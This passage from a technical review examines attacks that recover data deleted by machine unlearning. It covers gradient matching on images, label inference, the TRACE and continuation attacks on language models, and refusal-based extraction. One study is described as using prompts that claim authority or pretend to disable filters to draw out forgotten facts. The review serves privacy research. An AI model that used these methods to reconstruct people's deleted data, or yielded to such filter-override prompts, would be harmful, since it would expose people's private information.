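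TV is the total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, and α sets its weight. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 has a total variation of 0.2, while a row with values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 has a total variation of 1.6. The penalty steers the search away from images that look like static. The attack assumes nothing else about what images look like, and it uses no reference data.

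The gradient also depends on the image's label. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the label, but an attacker could instead try every label or let the search adjust it along with the pixels. When Hu and colleagues let the search adjust the label on CIFAR-100, the results looked about as good as with a known label.

### A test that suits the attack

Hu and colleagues trained each network on 80% of the training images, which they treated as public, then fine-tuned it on the other 20%, which represented the developer's private data. In the main test, the fine-tuning lasted one epoch and the developer removed one private image. They used a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 for STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs.

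After one-step unlearning, the reconstructions were detailed enough to identify the objects. The attack mostly failed after exact unlearning, in which the developer repeated the fine-tuning without the deleted image.

The success against one-step unlearning is not very surprising, because the difference between the models is the image's gradient by construction. The attacker is at a slight disadvantage because the developer computes g at the parameters from before the fine-tuning, while the attacker computes g(x′) at the parameters from after it. The experiment shows that an attacker can often reconstruct a single image from its gradient, and that this unlearning method reveals the gradient. It doesn't show how well the attack would work against methods such as SCRUB or SalUn, which take many steps and also train on retained data.

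Hu and colleagues also report accurate reconstructions of chest X-rays and of records from a German credit dataset, with 24 numbers per record. The credit results are more convincing because chest X-rays resemble one another. A fair test for the X-rays would check whether the reconstruction is closer to the deleted X-ray than another patient's X-ray is.

### Full retraining, more epochs and more images

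Exact unlearning can also expose an image if the private dataset is tiny. Suppose there are eight private images and they all fit in one batch. The original model takes one step along the average gradient of all eight, and the retrained model takes one along the average of the other seven. Subtracting gives

θ_retrained − θ_original = (η/8)·(g − average gradient of the other seven)

The forgotten image's gradient is still there, mixed with an average of the other images' gradients. With thousands of images, training takes many steps in random order, and two runs diverge for reasons unrelated to the forgotten image. Hu and colleagues blame this randomness for the attack's failure on larger datasets.

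With eight private images, Hu and colleagues could recognise some of the objects even after exact unlearning. They measured quality with LPIPS, which compares two pictures through the features of a trained network. Identical pictures score 0, and the researchers treat reconstructions scoring above 0.5 as too blurred to matter. The average score was 0.339 after exact unlearning and 0.319 after the one-step method. With only eight images, that difference is too small to support their conclusion that approximate unlearning leaks more in this setting. The best single reconstruction, with an LPIPS of 0.024, came from exact unlearning.

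The other figures for the same images seem to contain a mistake. PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better, and a PSNR of 25.2 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.055. The results list these two numbers under different unlearning methods, so two of the rows are probably swapped.

Longer fine-tuning, which Hu and colleagues tested up to three epochs, made the attack somewhat less accurate. Quality fell most after exact unlearning, which they again attributed to randomness. Another likely reason, for the one-step method, is that more training moves the original model further from the point where the developer computed g, so the attacker's gradients match g less well.

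Removing many images together was a bigger obstacle. The parameters then change by the sum of all the images' gradients, and the attacker has to find a whole set of images that would produce this sum. When the developer removed 128 CIFAR-10 images at once, Hu and colleagues could show five recognizable reconstructions. From groups of 8, 16 and 32 CIFAR-100 images, they recovered only a few well. Grouping deletions therefore protects most people's images but doesn't guarantee that any particular person's image is safe.

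A user who can only query the model can't compute the difference in parameters. Hu and colleagues suggest that such a user could build a substitute for each version and compare the substitutes, but they doubt it would work. If the substitutes were as rough as the ones Xiao and colleagues built, their errors would probably hide the effect of one deleted photograph.

### Inferring labels from saved answers

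Users can still try to find out which class lost data. Hu and colleagues' second attack needs only the class probabilities from both versions:

1. While the original model is in service, start from random noise and change the pixels until the model assigns the image to a chosen class with 99.9% confidence. The attacker works out which changes help by querying slightly altered copies.
2. Make ten such probing images for each class and save the model's answers.
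3. After the update, send the same images to the unlearned model.
4. For each class, compute the average drop in confidence. The class with the largest drop is the attacker's guess.

Zheng and colleagues also create artificial images to find a missing class, but they judge the images using only the unlearned model. Hu and colleagues' attacker has a separate baseline for every class, from the answers saved in step 2, but must prepare before the deletion.

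Hu and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on 512 STL-10 photographs, about 50 from each of ten classes. They removed part or all of one class at a time. The table shows how often the attack identified the right class, with one trial per class.

| Share of the class removed | One-step unlearning, 10 probes | One-step unlearning, 5 probes | Exact unlearning, 10 probes | Exact unlearning, 5 probes |
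|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (about 5 images) | 90% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the attack clearly works when the developer removes at least half of a class, even after exact unlearning.

The attack largely fails when the developer removes about five images and repeats the fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues note that it still recognised classes 3 and 4 with ten probes per class. But it named class 4 in six of the ten trials, whatever the developer had removed, and in eight of ten with five probes, so its success on class 4 is not evidence of a leak. Confidence in that class evidently tends to fall whenever the developer repeats the fine-tuning. An attacker who had seen a few updates without deletions could measure the usual drop for each class and subtract it.

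The attack can also identify several classes at once by picking those with the largest drops. It found two of three affected classes in one trial and four of five in another. Random guessing would find an average of 30% in the first trial and 50% in the second, so these two trials are weak evidence.

### Filtering out the retained data

Most practical unlearning methods also train on retained data to keep the model accurate. For one step of such a method, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025), in *WARP*, write the change approximately as

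θ_unlearned − θ_original ≈ η·(α·g_f − g_r)

where g_f is the gradient of the forgotten image, g_r is the average gradient of a batch of retained images, and α is now the weight the owner gives to forgetting. An attacker who matches the whole difference looks for an image that explains both parts, and no single image does.

Their attack filters the difference first. It requires both sets of parameters and a probe set of 100 training images, which are its reference data:

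1. Compute the gradient of every probe image in the original model and again in the unlearned model.
2. For each model, find the main directions in which these gradients lie, using the singular value decomposition. Keep enough directions to account for 90% of the gradients' total squared length.
3. Remove from the parameter difference everything that lies along the unlearned model's main directions.
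4. Keep only the part of the remainder that lies along the original model's main directions.
5. Search for an image whose gradient matches the result.

If the columns of U_org and U_u are the main directions for the original and the unlearned model, steps 3 and 4 amount to

estimate of g_f = U_org·U_orgᵀ · (I − U_u·U_uᵀ) · (θ_unlearned − θ_original)

up to a positive multiple. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. The published formula puts a minus sign in front of the difference, which would turn the estimate into −g_f under the expression for the update above.

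A small example shows the filter's benefit and drawback. Let the retained gradient be (3, 0, 0), the forgotten image's weighted gradient be (1, 2, 0), and unrelated drift add (0, 0, 0.5). The parameters change in the direction (−2, 2, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.31 to the forgotten gradient. Suppose the unlearned model's main direction is the first axis and the original model's main directions are the first two axes. Step 3 leaves (0, 2, 0.5), and step 4 leaves (0, 2, 0), which has a similarity of 0.89. The filter has removed the retained gradient and the drift, but also the part of the forgotten gradient along the first axis.

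The method works only if retained images have similar gradients in both models and the forgotten image's gradient direction is prominent only in the original model. Maheri and colleagues argue that unlearning suppresses that direction. This isn't obvious, because a model usually has a small gradient on an image it fits well, and raising the loss tends to make the gradient larger. Step 4 also requires the forgotten gradient to lie mostly in the span of the probe images' gradients. A single ResNet-18 layer can have over two million parameters, but the gradients of 100 images span at most 100 dimensions. The researchers don't report how much of the true gradient survives the filter, so the case for the filter rests on the quality of the reconstructions.

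### How much the filter helps

Maheri and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The owner removed one image with NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on forgotten data with training on retained data, in this case a batch of five images. The attacker knew the removed image's label. Maheri and colleagues used GIFD, an existing method that searches the images a trained generator can produce instead of adjusting pixels freely. The generator is a second source of outside knowledge, much richer than Hu and colleagues' smoothness penalty.

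The table shows averages over 100 forgotten images. SSIM measures similarity in structure, and identical pictures score 1.

| Measure | GIFD on the whole difference | GIFD after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | 8.28 dB | 10.74 dB |
| Mean squared pixel error (lower is better) | 0.174 | 0.100 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.630 | 0.564 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.098 | 0.117 |

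The filter improved every measure, and the gain in PSNR is large compared with the reported uncertainty of about 0.3 decibels. But the reconstructions are still poor. If brightness were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a plain mid-grey rectangle would have a squared error of 1/12, or 0.083, and a PSNR of 10.8 decibels. The filtered attack does no better than this rectangle when compared pixel by pixel. Its LPIPS is also above 0.5, which Hu and colleagues treat as too blurred, although they worked with smaller pictures.

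Pixel error is a harsh test, since a recognisable dog that is slightly out of place scores badly. A better control for an attack that uses a generator would give the generator the correct label but no gradient. If those pictures scored almost as well as the attack's, most of the apparent recovery would come from the generator. Maheri and colleagues don't give figures for Hu and colleagues' original search, so the table shows the benefit of the filter but not the improvement over unlearning inversion.

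The test is still fairly easy for the attacker, because five retained images interfere with the reconstruction much less than the thousands an owner would normally use. The reconstruction experiments also cover only one unlearning method, NegGrad+.

### Recognising an image from its change in gradient

An attacker who already has a candidate image only needs to determine whether the owner deleted it. Maheri and colleagues compute the candidate's gradient in both models and subtract one from the other. They do the same for 1,000 test images and measure how unusual the candidate's change is compared with theirs. The test images serve as reference data, much as they would when calibrating a score from the Reminiscence Attack.

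On CIFAR-10, the attack's AUC against six unlearning methods ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. The version of LiRA that imitates the unlearning, which uses only the unlearned model's outputs, had a lower AUC against all six, between 0.51 and 0.73. The contrast was clearest for SFRon, where the attack's AUC was 0.67 and LiRA's was 0.51. Because an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, an owner who tested only the outputs would have thought SFRon almost perfectly safe.

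The advantage disappears when an attacker must be nearly certain. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 test images, comparing gradients caught 0.4% of the images forgotten with NegGrad+, while LiRA caught 1.2%. LiRA also did better at that rate against three of the other five unlearning methods.

Maheri and colleagues also found that images with larger gradients in the original model were easier to detect after unlearning. They measured detection with LiRA, but gradient size may also help explain why Hu and colleagues could rebuild some images much better than others. Removing an image with a large gradient changes the parameters more, so its effect is easier to distinguish from the other changes.

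### Training a generator on the difference

*ReTrace* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to steer a generator towards images that the two versions of the model treat differently, instead of matching gradients to the parameter difference. The network is trained with reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error from a reward. The paper reports that the attack recovers up to 73.1% of individual samples.

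According to Papernotes' *ReTrace*, an apparently machine-written summary of the paper, the attacker needs both versions of the model and a public dataset similar to the training data, but none of the training data itself. The procedure is:

1. Draw a list of random numbers, let a small network modify it, and give the result to a finished image generator.
2. Run the generated image through both versions and score how differently they respond.
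3. Use the score as a reward to train the small network. The generator and the two models stay fixed.
4. Generate many images and keep the one with the highest score. To imitate a whole deleted class, keep a larger group of high scorers.

For an attacker who can only query the models, the score is the distance between the two lists of class probabilities. An attacker who can also compute the loss adds the difference in loss. One with the parameters adds a comparison of how each model's loss responds to changes in the pixels. The attacker then rescales the total to between 0 and 1.

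Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal result of this training is a distribution in which each image x has a probability proportional to

p₀(x)·exp(s(x)/τ)

where p₀(x) is its probability before the training, s(x) is its score and τ controls how strongly the score counts. With τ at 0.2, an image that scores 0.9 gains a factor of e⁴, or about 55, over one that scores 0.1. But if the generator can't produce an image, p₀ is zero and no score can bring it back. What the attacker recovers therefore depends on the generator as well as on the models.

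### Individual images or typical ones

Papernotes lists these results for approximate unlearning. The last column gives an "intra-class baseline", presumably the average error between two images of the same class.

| Dataset | Access | Mean squared error | Success rate | Intra-class baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Queries only | 0.24 | 55.9% | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | Parameters | 0.17 | 73.1% | 0.16 |
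| Food-101 (photographs of dishes) | Parameters | 0.16 | 65.3% | 0.13 |
| PathMNIST (images of tissue) | Parameters | 0.19 | 59.7% | 0.13 |

If that reading of the baseline is right, the reconstructions are no closer to the deleted images than other pictures of the same class would be, so they are only weak evidence that the attack recovers individual samples.

This may be because the owner deletes whole classes, so the two versions of the model should disagree about almost any picture of the deleted class, including pictures that were never in the training set. An attacker who optimizes images for disagreement will then get typical members of the class rather than particular photographs. That would make ReTrace a better-guided form of model inversion, which is weaker than recovering exact content.

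The 73.1% success rate doesn't settle the matter, because Papernotes doesn't define success. Success probably doesn't just mean a low pixel error, since on CIFAR-100 unlearning inversion had a higher success rate than the query-only version of ReTrace (59.5% against 55.9%) despite a larger average error (0.33 against 0.24). If success means that the picture shows the right class, the 73.1% doesn't show whether the attack recovered individual images.

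Ma and colleagues compare their attack with unlearning inversion and HRec, the attack on linear models, which reached 43.0% on CIFAR-100. Both are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they work best when the owner removes a single record.

ReTrace does extend the range of attacks in other ways, since it works to some degree without the parameters and Ma and colleagues also used it on DistilBERT, a small language model. They report in the abstract a gain of nearly 100% over query-only baselines in BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. Papernotes gives BLEU scores of 2.8 and 4.6 for news texts. An exact copy scores 100, so even at 4.6 very little of the deleted wording was recovered.

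### A common benchmark

Each of these attacks looks best in the tests its inventors designed. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set out to compare such attacks under the same conditions in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, PrivUB, covers 21 attack and defence methods, ten unlearning techniques, ten models and eleven datasets.

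Three attacks reconstruct deleted data by comparing the original model with the unlearned one. Unlearning inversion and an attack on language models use the models' parameters and no extra dataset. In the third, the attacker uses only the models' output probabilities but needs an auxiliary dataset. Reference data can therefore partly make up for missing access, as it also does in ReTrace.

Qian and colleagues found that attacks designed for image classifiers could work well on language models with suitable changes, and vice versa. They also found that combining techniques, such as altering both the unlearned model and the inputs, could make attacks more effective. Fine-tuning an unlearned model exposed more than quantisation did, which stores the parameters with fewer digits to save memory. An owner can therefore increase the risk by adapting a model after the deletion, even if no attacker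 modifies it.

### Deletions in federated learning

In federated learning, the server is well placed to compare models because it receives every participant's changes. *DRAUN* presents an attack from that position, explains theoretically why attacks designed for a hosted model fail in this setting, and tests its own attack against five unlearning methods on five datasets. A participant can also be the attacker. *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage* (Sheng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) considers a participant who objects to a deletion and exploits what it leaks about the deleted data. This participant can try to stop the shared model from forgetting, or make it perform badly on the deleted data in particular. The leak can therefore undermine the deletion itself, as well as harm the privacy of the person who left.

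## Rebuilding deleted text from language models

Gradient matching is hard to apply to text because an attacker can adjust a pixel in small steps but can't do the same with a word. Attacks on text instead build a passage piece by piece, using the probabilities that a language model produces. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for any opening it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An attacker with both versions of a model can look for text to which the original model gave a much higher probability than the unlearned one does.

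Most of the tests use the same public datasets. TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so a model can't have learned the answers anywhere else. MUSE contains BBC news published after August 2023. WMDP is a benchmark about hazardous knowledge, but the experiments below use only its collection of harmless biology papers.

The usual measure of success is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the deleted text's words that appear in the reconstruction in the same order. If the deleted text is "the patient reported mild chest pain" and the attacker produces "the patient has chest pain", four of the six deleted words match, so the recall is 67%. Researchers count a recall of 100% as an exact recovery, although the reconstruction may contain extra words.

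### Continuing a text from its opening

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, assume that the model's owner uses exact unlearning and that the attacker knows how the deleted text begins. In most of their tests the attacker has the first half of each sentence, and on TOFU the attacker has the question and tries to recover the answer. The attacker also needs both the original and the unlearned model, or at least the original model's probabilities, saved before the deletion.

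The attack treats the original model as a blend of the retrained model and an imaginary model that knows only the deleted texts. If q stands for the imaginary model's probabilities, then

p_original ∝ p_retrained^(1−λ) · q^λ

where λ, between 0 and 1, is larger the more the original model learned from the deleted texts. Solving for q gives, up to a constant,

log q = log p_retrained + w·(log p_original − log p_retrained)

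with w = 1/λ. At w = 1 this is simply the original model. A larger w exaggerates whatever the deleted texts had changed.

Suppose a deleted medical record starts with a patient's name and "was diagnosed with". The original model gives "flu" a 40% probability and "asthma" 30%, while the retrained model gives them 50% and 5%. With w = 2, the formula squares the original probability and divides by the retrained one, which gives 0.4²/0.5 = 0.32 for "flu" and 0.3²/0.05 = 1.8 for "asthma". The attacker therefore chooses "asthma", although the original model alone would have continued with "flu", and repeats the calculation for the next token.

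Very rare tokens can make this method pick the wrong token. If a nonsense token has a probability of one in a million in the original model and one in ten trillion in the retrained model, it gets a value of 10, which is higher than the value for "asthma". The attacker therefore ignores every token that is less than 1/100,000 as likely as the top token in the original model.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and the larger LLaMA2-7B, on each dataset. They then removed 10% of the data and fine-tuned again from the same starting point. The table shows the percentage of deleted texts that each method continued exactly.

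| Dataset | Model | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | LLaMA2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | LLaMA2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | LLaMA2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The retrained model is a control. It almost never finds the right continuation, so luck and general knowledge explain very little of the other results.

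An attacker with a saved copy of the original model could have recovered much of this text without any deletion. The difference between the last two columns shows how much the deletion adds. On MUSE, it more than doubles the recoveries for Phi-1.5 but adds only 5.4 percentage points for LLaMA2-7B. Wu and colleagues also found that the gain shrinks as the original model is trained for longer, since memorised text is easier to extract from the original model alone.

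The best w was 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for LLaMA2-7B. Wu and colleagues found these values by checking the results against the deleted MUSE texts, which a real attacker couldn't do. But the attack still beat the original model on TOFU and WMDP with the same values, so it doesn't seem to depend on tuning w for each dataset.

To simulate a more harmful case, the researchers had another language model write 1,000 fictional patient records, then deleted 100 of them. An attacker who knew details such as a patient's name, birth date and visit date recovered 14% of the deleted records exactly using the original model, none using the retrained model, and 21% using both. Adding the retrained model therefore recovered only seven more records, and the original model had trained on the records for 11 epochs, compared with two or three in the other tests.

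The attack recovered less text after approximate unlearning than after retraining. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, it recovered 7.0% of the answers using the original model alone. Adding the unlearned model raised this to between 7.3% and 9.0% for six approximate methods, and to 12.0% for retraining. Wu and colleagues explain that approximate methods often damage the model, so the difference between the original and unlearned models reflects that damage as well as the deletion. But they also set w to 1.2 for the approximate methods and 2.0 for retraining. Since w = 1 ignores the unlearned model, the lower setting may account for part of the gap.

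### Finding the words without an opening

*TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that needs no part of the deleted text. The attacker has the model's parameters from before and after unlearning and uses no reference data.

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Training on a text changes the embeddings of the tokens in that text and usually leaves the rest the same. Unlearning by gradient ascent on the deleted texts therefore changes the embeddings of the tokens they contain. The attacker compares the embeddings from before and after unlearning and keeps every token whose embedding has changed. This reduces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens to a short list, but the attacker still doesn't know the order of the tokens or which text each came from.

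To put them in order, the attacker needs a way to recognise a deleted sentence. *TRACE* uses perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a model finds a text. If a model gives each token in a sentence a probability of 20%, the perplexity is 5, as if the model were choosing among five equally likely tokens every time. Unlearning should raise the perplexity of the deleted texts, so the attack scores a sequence as

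score = (perplexity after − perplexity before) / (perplexity before)^A

The top of the fraction measures how much less likely the unlearned model finds the sequence. The bottom penalises text that the original model already found implausible. With the exponent A set to 1, three invented sequences show why the score needs both parts:

| Sequence | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Increase | Score |
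|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted sentence | 5 | 50 | 45 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 2,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary sentence | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |

An attacker needs both measurements, because choosing by the increase in perplexity alone would pick the gibberish, and the original model's perplexity alone doesn't distinguish the deleted sentence from the ordinary one.

In the attack itself, A grows with the length of the sequence:

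A = α + β·log(length)

Even a deleted sentence can have a high perplexity after its first few words, when the model has little context. A small exponent at first keeps such beginnings from being discarded, and the exponent then grows so that later text must be more fluent.

The attacker ranks every sequence twice, once with α at 2 and once with α at 6. In most of the tests β is 0.5, so the exponents for a 20-token sequence are about 3.5 and 7.5. With the smaller exponent, the deleted sentence in the table scores 0.16, while a very predictable sentence whose perplexity rises only from 2 to 2.2 scores 0.018. With the larger exponent, the predictable sentence scores higher, at 0.0011 compared with 0.0003 for the deleted one. The attacker can therefore use the second ranking to find fluent deleted sentences that the unlearning changed only slightly. Using the same α for both rankings made the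 attack less accurate.

### Two stages of searching

A search that always follows the best score tends to fill up with near-copies of one sentence. *TRACE* avoids this by collecting a varied set of beginnings before completing any of them:

1. Take the tokens on the short list that could begin a sentence, such as those with a capital letter or an opening quotation mark.
2. Extend every beginning with every token on the list, and keep the highest-scoring results under each of the two rankings.
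3. Group the beginnings that share most of their words. Repeat step 2 until the number of groups falls to N, roughly the number of texts the attacker hopes to find.
4. Complete the surviving beginnings with a narrower search. A sentence is finished when the model produces its end marker, when perplexity keeps rising after a full stop, or when the text reaches a maximum length.
5. Set aside the beginnings that a finished sentence already covers, and repeat step 4 for the rest.

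In the main tests, the owner deleted eight texts at a time, N was 12, and step 2 kept 60 beginnings under each ranking. Choosing N this way relies on the number of deleted texts, which an attacker might not know, but changing N had little effect on recovery. With LLaMA2-7B on MUSE, the attack recovered 93.75% of the texts when N was 10 and 95% when N was 14.

### How much TRACE recovered

The next table gives the percentage of texts recovered word for word after gradient ascent, over ten random batches of eight. The MUSE texts are single sentences. "Original only" is the same two-stage search, but it ranks sequences by the original model's perplexity alone.

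| Model | TOFU: TRACE | TOFU: original only | MUSE: TRACE | MUSE: original only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 78.8% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.0% | 47.5% | 93.8% | 31.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95.0% | 28.8% | 93.8% | 37.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 93.8% | 33.8% | 92.5% | 35.0% |

The simpler search does surprisingly well, because it has the same short list of words. Comparing the two versions accounts for the rest.

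The tests also covered negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler variant of gradient ascent that makes the forgotten text less likely than it was in the original model. Four more methods combine gradient ascent or NPO with either training on retained data or keeping the model's outputs on that data steady. These additions also change the embeddings of retained words, so the short list gets longer. On TOFU with LLaMA2-7B, TRACE stayed at 90% or above, but the simpler search fell to 7.5%, probably because it kept finding fluent retained sentences.

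These percentages are the share of deleted texts that the attacker recovered. They don't measure how many of the attacker's reconstructions were false, and someone without the originals would have to guess which ones were real.

The WMDP texts were up to 512 tokens long. Wu and colleagues' attack got the first ten words of each text and TRACE got none, but with LLaMA2-7B, TRACE's average recall was still more than twice as high. The comparison favors TRACE because the owner used approximate unlearning, which gave the older attack its weakest results, and because TRACE had the model's parameters, while the older attack can work from probabilities. TRACE also did better on descriptions of public figures when both attacks started from the same two to ten words.

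### What limits the attack

TRACE recovered less text when more was deleted at once. With LLaMA2-7B on TOFU after gradient ascent, the share recovered fell from 95.0% for a batch of 8 to 88.8% for 32 and 71.1% for 128. A wider search partly offset this loss. On MUSE after NPO, keeping three times as many beginnings raised recovery from a batch of 32 from 86.6% to 92.8%. Deleting in groups therefore protects text from TRACE less than it protected images from gradient matching.

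How the attacker short-lists tokens depends on the model's embeddings. Some models, including Qwen2.5-3B, use the same embedding table to read and predict tokens. Training such a model changes every row of the table, because each prediction involves the whole vocabulary. The rows for the deleted words still tend to change most, so the attacker keeps the 6,000 tokens with the largest changes. With this short list, the attack recovered 67.5% of the TOFU texts after gradient ascent.

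An owner could also freeze the embeddings during unlearning, which would leave the attacker with no list at all. *TRACE* doesn't test this, but it does test an attacker who sees only the two models' token probabilities and must search the whole vocabulary. This should be a fair guide, since the score itself needs only probabilities. The results are for TinyLlama on MUSE after NPO:

| Epochs of original training | With parameters | With probabilities only |
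|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.3% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 76.3% | 55.0% |
| 6 | 83.8% | 57.5% |

Freezing the embeddings would therefore probably weaken the attack without stopping it. It might help more in models with larger vocabularies, where the attacker has more wrong paths to follow.

The table also shows that recovery depends heavily on memorisation. Fine-tuning for four epochs instead of five cut recovery by a third, even when the attack had access to the parameters. The main tests used five epochs of fine-tuning on a few thousand short texts. A text that a model saw once among billions of others would probably be far harder to recover, but none of these experiments tested this.

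Further training after the deletion weakens the attack slightly. When the owner fine-tuned the unlearned LLaMA2-7B on up to 500 retained texts, more embeddings changed and reconstruction got worse, but it still outperformed the simpler search. The attack recovered 95% of the MUSE texts both before and after the unlearned model was compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Removing half of the model's parameters hampered the attack, but it also lowered the perplexity of the deleted texts from 16 to 5, so it partly undid the deletion.

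Retraining was the strongest protection. With TinyLlama after four epochs, TRACE recovered 5% of the deleted sentences when the owner retrained the model, compared with 51.3% after NPO. Retraining changes the embeddings of nearly every word in the dataset, which would make the short list useless. That can't fully explain the difference, because the attacker without a list still recovered 27.5% after NPO. Two separately trained models also differ slightly on many sentences, which probably makes the deleted ones harder to pick out. An attacker who already knows the opening avoids most of that search, which may be why Wu and colleagues recovered so much more from retrained models.

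Both of these are two-version attacks. The remaining attacks use nothing but the unlearned model's written replies, and they recover less.

### Finding out what a model refuses to discuss

Some unlearning methods train a language model to decline questions about the forgotten data. These refusals can reveal what the owner removed. If a medical chatbot answers every question about a patient except one about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests that the deleted data included the patient's HIV treatment.

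Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, turn this into a search called Targeted Active Search. Its reference data are retained questions, which the attacker knows the owner did not remove:

1. Replace the names in the retained questions with blanks, which gives a set of templates such as "Where was ___ born?" and a list of names.
2. Put a name into a template, ask the model, and check whether the reply reads like a refusal.
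3. Keep a running estimate of how suspicious each name is and how informative each template is. A template that draws refusals for many unrelated names loses weight.
4. Choose the next question by drawing a random value around each estimate and taking the highest. The draws vary more for names with few queries behind them, so those names still get a chance.
5. Ask the same set of questions about each of the leading names, and pick out those that draw clearly more refusals than the rest.
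6. Put the chosen names into every template and keep the questions that the model refuses.

Au and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on three language models. DUSK and PISTOL are further unlearning benchmarks, and each PISTOL question is about an ordered pair of names.

| Dataset | Candidates | Queries | Correct target found | Forgotten questions recovered | Recovered questions that were right |
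|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 71 names | 500 | 100% | 86.1% | 68.0% |
| PISTOL | 552 pairs | 1,000 | 100% | 95.4% | 65.8% |
| TOFU | 223 names | 5,000 | 100% | 87.3% | 57.6% |

The search found the right name or pair in every run, while random questioning with the same number of queries succeeded in only 18.5% of the TOFU runs. On PISTOL, the search also beat an attacker who tried all 18,216 combinations, which gave the right answer 88.9% of the time. A model that has learned to refuse questions about one pair often refuses questions about related pairs too, so the search tests the leading candidates again until it can tell them apart.

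However, at least a third of the questions it recovered were wrong. Another language model judged the matches by topic, so a "recovered" question may not have the original wording.

The published saving of up to 99.7% of queries also relies on a generous comparison. It compares 2,488 queries, the average on TOFU when the search stops early, with all 804,138 combinations of 223 names and 3,606 templates. But the attacker first merges these templates into 74 standard questions and keeps the 30 with short, definite answers. That leaves 6,690 combinations, less than three times the number of queries used. Without the merging, the search found the right name in 87.5% of runs.

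Au and colleagues say that their attacker has no list of candidates containing the target, but in practice the list of names must include the target. They assume that the owner removed only some facts about a person and that other questions about that person remain. If the owner had removed every mention of the person, the name would not be on the list and the search could not find it.

The standard tests of forgetting don't detect this leak. After NPO on PISTOL, the models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, yet the attack recovered 96.1% of the forgotten questions. A model that gave a plausible false answer instead of refusing might hide the target better, since the attack relies only on detecting refusals.

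### Regaining a fact is not rebuilding a text

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who already has a question can get the forgotten answer. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on TOFU and used four methods to make it forget two invented authors. They then asked 40 questions about those authors in eight styles. Some prompts claimed authority or pretended to switch off the model's filters, while others asked for a summary or posed the question as multiple choice. A second language model rewrote prompts that failed, and a third scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed. The researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

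Microsoft Research, which employs some of the researchers, presented the study in November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that forgotten facts came back in up to 84.3% of tests. That figure is the average over the eight styles for RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal features for the forgotten data. The other three methods averaged 72.8% to 75.3%. The model scored 87.5% before any unlearning, so by this measure the unlearning achieved little.

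The tricks in the prompts may have mattered less than the headline result suggests. Prompts that simply told the model to answer from its training data scored between 77.5% and 82.5%. Multiple-choice prompts scored lowest, at 45% to 70%.

The scores probably overstate the leak. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Two of the three errors were false answers counted as leaks. One question was about an author's parents, who are a florist and a game developer in the training data. A model's reply gave their jobs as architect and journalist but still scored 0.739, presumably because it had the expected form.

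Some correct answers are also easy to guess. In one published success, a model answered that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Gupta and colleagues don't report how a model that had never seen the two authors would score on the same prompts, so readers can't tell how much of the 84.3% comes from memory rather than guessing. Other replies do show memory. One model named Al-Kuwaiti's prize as the Prix Goncourt, and another repeated a long sentence about how the second author's parents had shaped his writing.

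That last reply reproduced a training text almost word for word, but the score doesn't require this. A reply can reveal a fact in new words, and part of an answer is enough to pass 0.2. The difference hardly matters to a person who asked for a diagnosis to be deleted, because revealing it in any words does the harm. But the wording does matter to a publisher who wants an article removed, and a high rate of correct answers is weak evidence that an attacker could rebuild the article.

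Translating the questions gave much lower figures. Gupta and colleagues asked the models the same questions in seven other languages, without any tricks, and counted 33 leaks in 1,116 replies, or 2.95%. They measured overlap in wording instead of using the judge. They found no leaks in three of the languages, Japanese, Hindi and Arabic, but if they compared the replies with the English answers, even a correct reply in Japanese would have scored close to zero.

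## Defences and what they cost

Forgotten data can leak through traces left in the unlearned model or through differences between that model and the original. Most defences address only one of these leaks, and fixing the first can make the second worse.

### Scrubbing the hidden layers with OUR

Xiao and colleagues designed a defence against their own attack, which they call Orthogonal Unlearning and Replay (OUR). It has two phases:

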